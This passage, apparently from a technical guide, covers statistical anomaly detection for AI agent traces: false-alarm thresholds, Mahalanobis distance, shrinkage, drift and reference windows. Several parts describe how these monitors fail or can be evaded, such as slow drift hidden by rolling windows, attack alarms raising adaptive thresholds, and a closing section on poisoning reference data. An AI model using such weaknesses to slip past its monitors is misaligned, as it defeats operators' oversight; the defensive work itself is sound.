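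The guarantee also applies to all normal traces together, not to each task separately. If supplier claims make up 5% of traffic but produce all the false alarms, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1% means the detector flags 2% of normal supplier claims. Giving each task its own threshold solves this, but each task then needs at least 999 traces of its own.

### Alert budgets

The time available for review can also determine the threshold. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on alerts can read 36 traces at ten minutes each. If the agents produce 5,000 traces a day, the operator can set the threshold at the score that 0.72% of recent traces exceed, or send the 36 highest-scoring traces to the reviewer each day.

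Reviewing a fixed number of traces each day keeps the workload steady, but a team that reads 36 a day will still read only 36 when an attacker hijacks 200 sessions. A fixed score threshold would show the surge. An operator can combine the two by capping the number of traces people read and recording how many others exceeded the threshold. With heavy-tailed data, long legitimate jobs can fill the whole daily quota. Reserving part of the quota for each task or range of trace lengths prevents this.

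Another approach is to limit the share of alerts that are false to a level $\alpha$ that the operator will tolerate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the day's $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ traces with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds for conformal p-values, on average over held-out sets, even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out traces.

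Suppose the company accepts that half of its alerts are false. On a day when 8 hijacked and 5 normal traces score above all 999 held-out ones, all 13 have a p-value of 0.001. This is below $13\times0.5/5{,}000=0.0013$, so the procedure flags them all. To be flagged on its own, a hijacked trace would need a p-value of at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 held-out traces.

### Sophos's flagged command lines

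*Sophos AI at Black Hat USA '25*, by Gelman and Bergeron, describes a search for anomalies at a much larger scale. In January 2025, the security company Sophos recorded each day about 50 million different command lines, the text instructions that programs and administrators give to computers. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 50,000 false alarms a day, enough to occupy more than 1,000 reviewers at ten minutes per alarm.

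The team applied an isolation forest, a clustering method and a reconstruction-based score. They removed near-duplicates from the flagged commands and used OpenAI's o3-mini to label the rest as benign or malicious. The useful flagged commands turned out to be the harmless ones, which were rare, complicated and very varied. Analysts checked a week of results and found that nearly all the commands labelled benign were benign. Gelman and Bergeron don't report what share of the flagged commands was malicious, so precision can't be calculated for this case.

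Sophos added the harmless commands to the training data of a separate classifier for malicious commands, whose earlier benign examples were mostly simple. This raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.614 to 0.894 on a test set that experts had labelled from real incidents. With a simpler set of original training labels, the gain was smaller, from 0.707 to 0.769. On a test set from the three weeks after training, AUROC was already 0.998 and hardly changed, so that test did not reveal the problem.

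An operator of agents could likewise use the traces that reviewers clear to train a second-stage classifier. These traces should not go into the held-out set that determines the threshold, because that set has to remain a random sample of normal traces. Adding only high-scoring ones would raise the threshold and let more bad traces through.

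## Too many dimensions for the number of traces

A text embedding describes each trace with hundreds of numbers, but a newly deployed agent may have produced only a few hundred traces. The operator can't reliably estimate a large covariance matrix from so few, though collecting more will fix this. With so many dimensions, features unrelated to an anomaly also hide it, and collecting more traces doesn't help with that.

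### How estimation error inflates the distance

Suppose the traces have $d$ normally distributed features. If the operator knew the true average and covariance matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ of a normal trace would average $d$. If the operator estimates both from $n$ reference traces, the $D^2$ of a new normal trace averages

$$E[D^2]=\frac{d\,(n+1)(n-1)}{n\,(n-d-2)}.$$

The factor $(n+1)/n$ comes from the error in the estimated average and is negligible. The factor $(n-1)/(n-d-2)$ comes from inverting the estimated covariance matrix and becomes very large when $n$ is close to $d$.

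This problem doesn't show up in the average score of the reference traces. Because the covariance matrix was fitted to those traces, their $D^2$ averages exactly $d(n-1)/n$, whatever their distribution. The table uses 384 features, the length of Zavrak's text embeddings. With that many features, 0.1% of normal traces should exceed the chi-square cutoff of 475.

| Reference traces | Average $D^2$, reference traces | Average $D^2$, new normal traces | New normal traces above 475 |
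|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 383 | 1,684 | practically all |
| 1,000 | 384 | 625 | 99.8% |
| 5,000 | 384 | 416 | 3% |
| 150,000 | 384 | 385 | 0.1% |

Setting the threshold from the reference traces' own scores doesn't help either. A reference trace's $D^2$ can't exceed $(n-1)^2/n$, which is 498 for 500 traces, so the detector would still flag almost every new trace.

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain that the inverse is unreliable because the largest estimated variances tend to be too high and the smallest too low. If 384 uncorrelated features all have a true variance of 1, the variances estimated from 500 traces range from about 0.015 to 3.5, depending on the direction. A new trace that is one true standard deviation from the mean in the direction with the smallest estimated variance therefore appears to be about eight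 standard deviations away.

When $n$ is at most $d$, the distance can't be computed. A set of 300 traces varies in at most 299 directions, so at least 85 of the 384 directions have an estimated variance of zero, and the formula divides by zero. Some programs substitute a pseudoinverse, which ignores those directions. With continuous features, every reference trace then gets the same $D^2$, so the scores can't be used to tell a typical reference trace from an odd one.

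Engineers who monitor factory processes use a similar distance, and the statistics program JMP calculates separate limits for the data used in the fit and for later data. For 500 traces and 384 features, the correct 0.1% cutoff for new traces is about 2,700. This cutoff restores the intended false-positive rate but not the sensitivity. A trace that is unusual in one direction must lie about 15 standard deviations from the mean to have an even chance of being flagged, compared with 9.6 if the operator knew the true covariance matrix. With 5,000 traces and a corrected cutoff, the required distance falls to 9.8.

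The uncorrected chi-square cutoff needs far more data. Estimation error raises the average $D^2$ by roughly $d^2/n$, and the standard deviation of $D^2$ across normal traces is $\sqrt{2d}$. Keeping the increase to a tenth of that standard deviation takes about $7d^{1.5}$ traces, which is about 630 for 20 features and 53,000 for 384. The 3,840-number vectors described earlier would need 1.7 million, about eleven months of traffic at the company with 150,000 traces a month.

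### Good rankings with unusable thresholds

Estimation error harms the ranking less, because it inflates the scores of both normal and bad new traces. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested this on requests to a virtual assistant. They trained a language model on five examples of each kind of request, then used its 768 features to detect requests of an unfamiliar kind. AUROC was 0.850 with a covariance matrix estimated from 60 requests and 0.989 with one estimated from about 30,000. Most of the gain came within the first 400 requests, fewer than the 768 features.

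A score can therefore have a good AUROC even when its threshold is useless. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) looked for defects in photographs of manufactured products and materials. With 192 features, the distance had an AUROC of 0.925, but a chi-square cutoff meant to flag 0.3% of the flawless products flagged 99.8% of them.

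Adding altered copies of the training photographs lowered the false-positive rate to 13.5%, still 45 times the target. A larger network with 272 features had a better AUROC, 0.971, but a worse false-positive rate, 44.7%, even with the altered copies.

### Repairs and what they discard

The simplest fix is to set all correlations to zero by using a diagonal covariance matrix, as Naagarajan and Streif's score does. *MMDCP* (2025) uses a distance of this kind for data with more features than samples. As shown earlier, such a distance can miss traces that break a correlation. Ledoit and Wolf warn that imposing a structure only for convenience can produce an estimate very different from the true matrix.

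Shrinkage is a compromise between the estimated matrix $\hat\Sigma$ and a matrix with equal variances and no correlations:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma+\rho\,\bar\lambda I .$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance of the features, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. Shrinkage pulls every variance towards the average, so none is close to zero and the matrix always has an inverse. Ledoit and Wolf show that the best value is

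$$\rho=\frac{\beta^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2},$$

where $\beta^2$ is the expected squared error of $\hat\Sigma$, and $\alpha^2$ is the squared difference between the true matrix and the equal-variance one. Both depend on the unknown true matrix, but Ledoit and Wolf give a formula that estimates $\rho$ from the data. The formula needs no normal distribution, but it does assume finite fourth moments, so the operator should take logarithms of heavy-tailed features first. The minimum covariance determinant is no substitute for shrinkage, because it estimates the matrix from even fewer traces.

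Shrinkage lowers the scores of anomalies in directions that normally vary little. In the earlier two-feature example, the trace (1, −1) lay in a direction with variance 0.1 and had a $D^2$ of 20. Shrinkage with $\rho=0.1$ raises that variance to 0.19 and lowers $D^2$ to 10.5, below the 0.1% cutoff of 13.8.

Talur and colleagues compared these repairs when the assistant had only five examples of each kind of request. The table gives AUROC.

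| Dataset | Requests used for the covariance | Ordinary estimate | Diagonal | Shrinkage, $\rho=0.1$ | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, broad classes | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, fine classes | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |

On the three smallest samples, every repair was much better than none, and all of them performed about equally well. With 1,500 requests from CLINC150, the ordinary estimate did as well as the repaired ones. On Rippel and colleagues' product photographs, however, the diagonal version, which ignores correlations, had an AUROC of only 0.851, compared with 0.967 for the full matrix with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Shrinkage is the safer default because it keeps some information about correlations and did about as well as the diagonal version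 even on tiny samples.

### Dropping directions can drop the anomaly

Another fix is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the uncorrelated directions in which the reference traces vary most. The operator then computes the distance using only the top few directions. With 20 directions instead of 384, a reference set of 500 traces is large enough, because a new normal trace's $D^2$ averages about 21, close to the 20 it would average if the mean and covariance were known exactly.

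The usual rule is to keep enough directions to account for a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. In the two-feature example, the direction in which calls and tokens rise together accounts for exactly 95% of the variance. Keeping only that direction reduces the $D^2$ of (1, −1) from 20 to zero.

Rippel and colleagues found that dropping the directions that held the last 1% of the variance lowered AUROC from 0.967 to 0.934, while keeping only those directions gave 0.961. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results on CIFAR photographs, described earlier, follow the same pattern. But dropping directions can also help. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) kept 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions and made it practical to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class. In one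 layer of a CIFAR-10 network, AUROC for house numbers was 0.847 with separate matrices, compared with 0.733 with a shared matrix.

An operator who uses PCA can also score the part of the trace that PCA leaves out. *SubspaceAD* (2026), a method for detecting defects from a few normal images, uses the squared length of that remainder as its anomaly score. For (1, −1) the score is 2, while normal traces average 0.1. This score avoids dividing by small variances, but it treats all the dropped directions as equally variable.

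### A robot that reads gauges

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) encountered the estimation problem in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, a study of robots that read gauges at industrial sites. They trained one neural network on videos of successful readings and another on videos of known failures, such as a blocked view. Each network predicts the next frame of a ten-second video. If a video scores above both networks' thresholds, the system labels it as an anomaly. The researchers set the thresholds with 45 videos of successes and 37 of failures, and tested seven scores.

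Mahalanobis distance caught all 53 anomalous videos, which had shadows, glare or blur, at every threshold. The next best score, the error in predicting the network's internal representation of the next frame, caught 91% at the loosest threshold and 77% at a stricter one. But Ho and colleagues considered the prediction error more reliable. They found that the distance tended to overfit the calibration videos, and warned that it could mistake valid but different-looking successes for anomalies. Shrinkage and PCA made the distance more stable but made normal and anomalous videos harder to tell apart.

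The perfect detection rate is weak evidence here, because a distance that puts every unfamiliar video far above the threshold also catches every anomaly. The reported accuracy on normal videos doesn't rule this out. It is exactly 90% and 95% at thresholds set to accept 90% and 95% of calibration videos. A test set of 45 videos can give 88.9% or 91.1% but not 90%, so these figures may just be the settings repeated. The timing also suggests overfitting. In successful videos, the distance crossed the failure network's threshold almost at the start, about nine seconds before a human observer could judge the result.

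### Distances in many dimensions

The second problem, irrelevant features, remains even with unlimited reference traces, and it also affects scores that don't use a covariance matrix. It is often confused with distance concentration, in which all distances become similar as the number of dimensions grows. Beyer and colleagues proved in 1999 that if the amount the vectors' lengths vary becomes negligible compared with their average length, the gap between the nearest and farthest points becomes negligible compared with the nearest distance.

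With 384 independent features of variance 1, the distance between two normal traces averages 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 1. For a typical trace among 5,000 others, the nearest is about 24.5 away and the farthest about 31. With two features, the farthest would be well over a hundred times as far as the nearest. Distances between real embeddings usually vary more relative to their average, because the features are correlated.

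Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, argue that concentration is not the main problem. If a trace deviates in every feature, adding dimensions makes it easier to detect. A value two standard deviations from the average is unremarkable in one feature, but a trace that far out in all 384 features is about 44 from a typical normal trace, 16 standard deviations more than the usual 27.7.

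Extra features do harm when they are irrelevant to the anomaly, because they add noise that can hide it. Suppose a trace is six standard deviations from the mean in one feature and ordinary in the other 383. That one feature would be enough to flag the trace, but across all 384 features it raises the typical distance to another trace only from 27.7 to 28.4. If the score is the distance to the tenth nearest of 5,000 reference traces, about one in ten normal traces scores higher than this one. The relative Mahalanobis distance reduces this noise in some cases.

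An isolation forest has the same problem. The chance that a path of eight cuts misses the relevant feature rises from about 76% with 30 features to 98% with 384, so only about two trees in 100 use that feature. Even if those two trees isolate the trace with a single cut, its score rises only from 0.500 to about 0.507. Adding trees makes the score less noisy but doesn't increase this difference. Cuts at random angles don't solve the problem either, because the trace's deviation of six standard deviations shrinks to only about 0.3 standard deviations along a typical direction.

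Checking every feature separately causes too many false alarms. With 384 independent features, about 65% of normal traces would have at least one feature more than three standard deviations from its mean. Searching combinations of features is worse, because Zimek and colleagues point out that any trace looks like an outlier in some combination if the search tries enough of them. They also expect a single PCA for all traces to fail when different anomalies show up in different features.

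A practical compromise is to divide the features into a few groups before seeing the traces to be scored, and score each group separately. Suppose an operator has 20 behavioural summaries and a 384-number embedding, all normally distributed with known covariance, and can accept a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A single distance over all 404 features would catch under 4% of traces that are six standard deviations from the mean in one summary. Using one distance for the summaries and another for the embedding, each with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, would catch about 72% of them.

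### Hubs

In many dimensions, a few traces can be among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while many traces are not among the nearest neighbours of any. Zimek and colleagues call the first kind hubs and the second antihubs. Hubs arise because a trace slightly closer than usual to the centre also tends to be closer to other traces. With 384 independent features, if a trace's squared distance from the centre is two standard deviations below average, its squared distances to other traces are about 7% smaller than usual. That is about one standard deviation of such distances, enough to make it a near neighbour of many traces.

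Antihubs are far from most other traces, so a neighbour score can rank them as anomalies even though nothing about them is unusual. Hubs are a problem if the operator shows reviewers the nearest reference trace to explain an alert, because the same few traces keep appearing. A bad reference trace that is a hub would also lower the scores of many new traces. The operator can count how often each reference trace is among the ten nearest neighbours of the others, and read the ones with the highest counts. Hubs don't occur in all high-dimensional data, so the counts also show whether the reference set has any.

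### Checking the sample size

The formula for $E[D^2]$ assumes Gaussian features, which agent traces seldom have. An operator can measure the effect of estimation error directly by scoring normal traces that were not used in the fit.

1. Set aside at least 1,000 normal traces at random, keeping each customer's traces together. Use the rest to fit everything, including the scaling of features, the PCA directions and the amount of shrinkage.
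2. Score both sets and compare their median scores. For normally distributed features and an ordinary covariance estimate, the average $D^2$ of the held-out traces should be about $(n+1)/(n-d-2)$ times that of the fitted ones. With 384 features this ratio is 4.4 for 500 traces and 1.08 for 5,000. For neighbour scores, exclude each reference trace from its own neighbours, or its nearest distance will be zero.
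3. Refit with a quarter and then half of the reference traces, and score the same held-out traces each time. If their median score is still falling between half and all of the traces, the reference set is too small for that many features.
4. If the gap is large, try shrinkage, fewer features or separate groups, and repeat the comparison.
5. Set the final threshold with another set of held-out traces, because the choices in step 4 depended on the first set.

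Closing the gap doesn't prove that the detector works, because a score that ignores every feature would also close it. The operator also needs a few bad traces, real or constructed, to see what each repair has discarded. Step 2 is also worth repeating with the most recent traces held out instead of random ones. If the gap is small for the random traces but large for the recent ones, the reference set is big enough but out of date.

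## When normal behaviour changes over time

A reference set records how an agent behaved in one period, and ordinary events can change that behaviour later. A new version of the language model may make fewer tool calls and write more text between them. An edited prompt may make the agent confirm an address before every refund. A new tool adds calls that appear in no reference trace, which lowers tool coverage. The mix of customers changes when the shop starts selling to hotels that return twenty kettles at once. Requests also vary with the season, since people return more presents in January.

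Drift is the general name for such changes. It can make normal traces score high, and it can also make bad traces look normal.

### A change in correlation alone

Drift can ruin a Mahalanobis detector without changing the average or the spread of any feature. Take tool calls and tokens again, with a correlation of 0.9 in the reference set. After a model update, the agent sometimes packs several lookups into one long call and sometimes makes many short ones. The correlation falls to 0.5, while each feature keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1. If $\Sigma_0$ is the old covariance matrix and $\Sigma_1$ the new one, the average squared distance of a new normal trace is

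$$E[D^2]=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_0^{-1}\Sigma_1)=\frac{2-2(0.9)(0.5)}{0.19}=5.8,$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Before the update the average was 2. The increase comes from the direction in which calls rise while tokens fall. The variance there goes from 0.1 to 0.5, but the formula still divides by 0.1.

If the features are normally distributed, about 11% of normal traces now exceed the 99.9% cutoff of 13.8. At 5,000 traces a day, this produces about 540 false alarms a day instead of 5. Separate charts of tool calls and tokens would look the same as before. A chart of $D^2$ would show the problem within an hour, because the first 200 or so traces would produce about 22 alerts.

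The opposite change is harder to notice. If the correlation rises from 0.9 to 0.98, the average $D^2$ falls to 1.2 and false alarms become rarer. The trace (0.5, −0.5) is now five standard deviations from the average in the second direction, but its $D^2$ under the old reference is only 5, so the detector misses it. An operator should therefore investigate a fall in the average score as well as a rise.

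### Evidence from card fraud

Card payments are the best-documented case of drift, because banks process millions of them and eventually learn which were fraudulent. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) measured how much payments differ from day to day, using purchases made in shops with Belgian cards over 92 days in spring 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a random forest on 20,000 payments from each day to recognise which day a payment came from, and tested it on 5,000 more from each. The better the forest could tell the two days apart, the more their payments differed.

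The days fell into four groups that matched the calendar almost exactly: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays. Giving a fraud classifier each day's group hardly improved it, so a measurable shift in the data may matter little for detection. The area under the classifier's precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, rose from 0.199 to 0.204 on average and fell in two of the five test weeks.

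An operator can check whether normal behaviour has changed by training a classifier to tell last week's traces from the reference set. An AUROC near 0.5 on held-out traces suggests that little has changed. Unlike charts of single features, this test can detect changes in the correlations between features.

Keeping a fraud detector up to date is difficult because most labels arrive late. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) studied 21.8 million transactions from September 2013 to January 2014, 0.19% of them fraudulent. In their set-up, investigators check 100 alerts a day and label them immediately. The labels for all other transactions arrive a week later, once customers have had time to report fraud. The team retrained its classifiers every day.

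| Labels used for training | Average precision of the 100 daily alerts |
|---|---|
| Week-old labels only | 54.0% |
| Both kinds, pooled | 56.3% |
| Investigators' verdicts only | 60.9% |
| Both kinds, in two classifiers whose outputs are averaged | 69.7% |

A few hundred recent verdicts were more useful to the classifier than millions of older labels, likely because they were newer and because they concerned the most suspicious transactions, which are the ones the classifier has to rank correctly. Precision still dropped substantially in December, which the team attributes to Christmas shopping.

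Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, later extended the work to more than 75 million transactions. They created sudden changes by joining transactions from two non-consecutive months, and did this ten times. After the change, precision (the share of alerted cards that were compromised) fell by 12.5% for the classifier with week-old labels and by 7.7% for the averaged pair. They also left one classifier unchanged over ten months and 54 million transactions. Its results diverged from those of a classifier retrained daily, which they take as evidence of drift. (One sentence in the paper has the unchanged classifier doing better, probably by mistake.) Precision was highest in the month with the most compromised cards and low in the month with the fewest. It can therefore fall because attacks have become rarer, even if the detector is not out of date.

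*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested isolation forests, which train without labels, on IEEE-CIS, a public collection of online payments. One forest was trained on the earliest 60% of payments and then kept fixed, while four others were each trained on one of the four later periods. The fixed forest's F1 fell from 0.27 in the first later period to 0.20 in the last. The retrained forests' F1 scores were 6% to 10% higher, but these also declined.

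Fresher data probably doesn't explain even this small gain, because the forest that did best on the first period was trained on the third, which no operator could have had at the time. Ozechi also found that between 54% and 70% of the features had shifted significantly. But with 59,054 payments per period, a statistical test detects shifts too small to matter, and a classifier trained on labelled fraud showed no significant loss of performance.

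*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports a similar result on the same payment data. Of 428 features, 190 had shifted, but a classifier's accuracy did not consistently fall. An automatic drift alarm that monitored the classifier's errors used its whole retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial set-ups.

### Where agents differ from cardholders

The comparison with card fraud holds best for an agent's customers, whose behaviour also changes on weekends and holidays. It also holds for reviewers, who can read only a small share of the cases. It fails for the agent itself, because a model update changes all runs at once. The shop could go from 5 false alarms a day to 540 between one trace and the next. Cardholders change their habits separately, so their combined behaviour changes gradually and a bank can keep up by retraining every night.

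The shop also gets fewer labels than a bank does. Cardholders notice and report payments they didn't make, so after some weeks a bank can assume that the remaining payments were genuine. A customer whose records an agent has leaked may never find out. Traces that nobody flagged therefore remain unlabelled, and the operator can't measure recall on them.

However, an operator can test a model update in advance, whereas a bank can't test how its customers will shop at Christmas. The shop can run the new version on a few hundred saved tasks, with simulated refunds, and score the resulting traces with the current detector. In the correlation example, 100 such runs would produce about 11 alerts, compared with an expected 0.1.

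This works only if the operator knows about the update. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other systems, warns that a provider can change a hosted model or its prompt without notice. It proposes using a fixed set of items that people have already graded. If the model starts to grade these items differently, the model has changed, because the items have not.

The shop can send the same 100 texts to its embedding service every day. If the vectors that come back differ from earlier ones, the service has changed, and the shop has to embed the whole reference set again. The shop can also rerun a fixed set of tasks. If those traces look the same as before while live traces score higher, the change probably comes from the customers. Agents vary from run to run, so the shop should compare averages over many tasks.

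### Choosing the reference window

An operator has four main ways to choose the period that counts as normal. A fixed reference never changes. A rolling window contains, for example, the last 30 days. Exponential weighting uses all past traces but gives older ones less weight, by updating the average and covariance every day:

$$\mu_t=(1-\lambda)\,\mu_{t-1}+\lambda\,\bar x_t,\qquad \Sigma_t=(1-\lambda)\,\Sigma_{t-1}+\lambda\,S_t .$$

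Here $\bar x_t$ and $S_t$ are the average and covariance of day $t$'s traces. With $\lambda=1/16$, the data are 15 days old on average, about the same as in a 30-day window. The fourth option is to discard the old traces at each known release and refit on new ones.

The table shows the number of false alarms per day after the update lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5, if the operator keeps the cutoff at 13.8.

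| Reference | Immediately | After 3 days | After 15 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 540 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Rolling, 30 days | 540 | 290 | 31 | 5 |
| Exponential weighting, $\lambda=1/16$ | 540 | 180 | 18 | 7 |
| Refit after the release | 540 until the refit | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fixed reference keeps raising false alarms until somebody replaces it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows a similar weakness. Leong compared the latest scores from harmful-prompt classifiers with a frozen sample of earlier scores. On mixed production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent as intended unless the threshold was based on representative traffic.

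The rolling window has the opposite weakness, because it adapts to slow deterioration and so hides it. Suppose the agent checks the refund policy a little less carefully every week, and one of the shop's features drifts by 0.02 standard deviations a day as a result. After 200 days the feature has moved four standard deviations, which a fixed reference shows clearly. The average of a 30-day window lags only 15 days behind, so new traces appear just 0.3 standard deviations from normal on both day 50 and day 200. Exponential weighting with the same average age gives the same result. An attacker could also cause this kind of drift deliberately.

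A longer window helps detect slow drift but works less well after sudden changes. A 180-day window would increase the gap in this example to 1.8 standard deviations, but it would also keep traces from an old model in the reference for half a year. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off for drift alarms, where small windows suit sudden changes but can miss gradual ones.

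*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulated slow drift in an agent that chooses among six invented tools. For 50 steps the agent picked safe tools 75% of the time. Over the next 250 steps that share fell steadily towards 15% as the agent increasingly used riskier tools, but no step broke a rule. A rolling detector compared the last 30 steps with the agent's history. Its score peaked at 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by the end, although the drift continued. Fernandez attributes the fall to the drifted steps that had entered the history.

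The explanation is plausible, but the simulation is weak evidence for it, and the arithmetic of the lag is a better reason to distrust a rolling window. The simulation used one random seed, and 30 steps spread over six tools give a noisy estimate. In another scenario the choice of tools hardly changed, but the rolling score peaked at 0.227, so much of the fall from 0.388 to 0.270 could be noise. The rolling score also ended above the frozen-reference score in two of the three scenarios, though the two scores measure different things and aren't directly comparable. In the tool scenario, the frozen score didn't pass its alarm level until step 256, about 200 steps after the drift began.

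A frozen reference is only useful if the agent was behaving well when the operator collected it. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the quality of language models' dialogue declined from the first turn, so the baseline period already included some of the decline. One rule, developed on one model, compared later turns with a fixed baseline. On two other models, it raised alarms in 11 and 16 of 18 drifting dialogues, and in 6 and 3 of 12 stable ones.

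Since the fixed and rolling references fail in opposite ways, an operator can run both. The rolling reference produces the daily alerts, and the fixed one shows how far the agent's behaviour has changed since somebody last checked that it was acceptable. When the average score against the fixed reference passes a set limit, a reviewer reads a sample of recent traces before the operator adopts those traces as the new fixed reference.

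To keep attacks out, an operator may refit the detector only on traces that raised no alarm. This also removes the most extreme normal traces, so the covariance shrinks and the detector flags too many normal traces. With two normally distributed features and a cutoff meant to flag 5% of normal traces, it flags 8% after one such refit and nearly 12% after many. The effect is negligible at a 0.1% cutoff. Removing only the traces that a reviewer has confirmed as bad avoids most of these extra false alarms.

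### When to refit

The simplest policy is to refit on a schedule, and Dasari's experiments favour it over waiting for an alarm. Across 3,933 runs on synthetic data, network traffic and loans, Dasari compared periodic retraining with retraining when errors rose or when a statistical test detected a change. For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, the schedule was clearly more accurate after both sudden and gradual changes. On the synthetic data, it led by 8.6 points after sudden changes and by 10 to 16 points after gradual ones. The alarms did better only when old patterns kept returning. In these experiments, the correct label was available to the alarms immediately after every prediction. An agent's operator doesn't have such labels, so alarms would probably do worse on traces.

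Refitting at a known release should work even better if the release changes behaviour a lot. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studied forecasts around changes with a published date. When Australia's electricity market changed its settlement rules in October 2021, a range that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained only 51.5% over the next 400 days. An outcome outside the range corresponds to a false alarm from a novelty score, so the equivalent false-alarm rate was 48.5%, nearly five times the intended 10%.

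On that date, Li's method discards all earlier forecast errors and recomputes the range from later ones. In a simulation with a large change, the recomputed ranges were off by 3.5 percentage points on average at the 50th forecast, compared with 5.2 for the best of five methods that didn't know the date. When nothing had changed, restarting gave an error of 3.6 points, compared with 1.7 for one of the other methods. Restarting also did worse than all five after US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, most of which changed the forecast errors little. An operator should therefore replay saved tasks before each release and refit only if the scores change.

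The wait for new data depends on the number of features. By the earlier estimates, the example company needs eight hours to collect enough traces for 20 behavioural summaries and a 0.1% threshold. Collecting enough for a 384-number embedding without shrinkage takes 11 days. Replayed tasks can supply some of these traces if they resemble live traffic.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Instead of refitting the score, an operator can let the threshold follow it. The conformal threshold described earlier loses its guarantee under drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a correction after every observation. Applied to a novelty score, with a target alarm rate $\alpha$, the form of the rule that Li uses is

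$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\gamma\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where $q_t$ is the threshold, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if trace $t$ raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $\gamma=1$, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.999 and each quiet trace lowers it by 0.001. In the correlation example, the cutoff that flags 0.1% of normal traces rises from 13.8 to about 55. The threshold can get there after some 41 surplus alarms, whereas a fixed one produces 540 a day indefinitely.

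Adding up the corrections shows why the rule works. Over $M$ traces they sum to $\gamma$ times the difference between the actual and the intended number of alarms. If scores lie between 0 and $B$, the threshold can't leave that range by more than one step, so the alarm rate over the period differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{B/\gamma+1}{M}.$$

The bound holds however the traces change, but it is loose for rare alarms. With scores capped at 100 and $\gamma=1$, it is 2 percentage points after one day of 5,000 traces and takes 20 days to fall to 0.1 points. With a larger step, the threshold adapts faster but fluctuates more. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, note that the original rule requires knowing how fast the data change, and they add a procedure that tunes the step over time.

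Adjusting the threshold restores the number of alarms but not the ranking of traces. Suppose an agent runs out of control after the update, and its tool-call and token counts are both four standard deviations above average.

| Detector after the update | Cutoff | $D^2$ of this trace | Flagged? | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reference, old cutoff | 13.8 | 16.8 | Yes | 540 |
| Old reference, adjusted cutoff | 55 | 16.8 | No | 5 |
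| New reference | 13.8 | 21.3 | Yes | 5 |

The adjusted threshold is high because the old covariance exaggerates harmless differences between calls and tokens, and the runaway trace now scores lower than many harmless traces. Only refitting produces the correct result in both columns.

The long-run alarm rate also doesn't tell you much about the next trace. A threshold that is too low for half a month and too high for the other half can still produce the intended number of alarms. Li ran a simulation with a fixed step, and the error in the chance that the next range would contain the outcome levelled off at 6.5 to 7.8 percentage points and stayed there through the 5,000th forecast.

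A forecaster soon learns whether a forecast was wrong, but a detector's alarm may be false or may be a real attack, and the rule that adjusts the threshold counts both. If attackers hijack 200 sessions in a day, the resulting alarms raise the threshold and help later attacks pass. The operator can limit this by leaving out alarms that reviewers confirm as real, but then threshold updates have to wait for the review.

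Another approach keeps the old held-out traces and gives more weight to those that resemble current traffic. The weights come from a classifier trained to separate old traces from new ones. When Leong tried this on embeddings from four safety classifiers, it failed for three of them. The embeddings had so many dimensions that the weighting classifier separated old from new perfectly, and every old example received the same minimum weight. On one type of shift, reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the share of correctly covered cases by 20.5 and 33 percentage points for two of the safety classifiers. But no weighting can help after an update that makes every new trace unlike the old ones, because none of the held-out traces then resemble current traffic.

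## Traces and reference data shaped by an adversary

A rolling reference can mask slow drift, and an outsider can cause that drift on purpose. Outsiders write part of every trace, because customers write the requests and strangers write the emails and web pages that the agent reads. They can make a bad trace look ordinary. They can also poison the reference set by feeding it traces that make a later attack look ordinary. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, mention the cruder option of causing so many false alarms that the operator turns the detector off.

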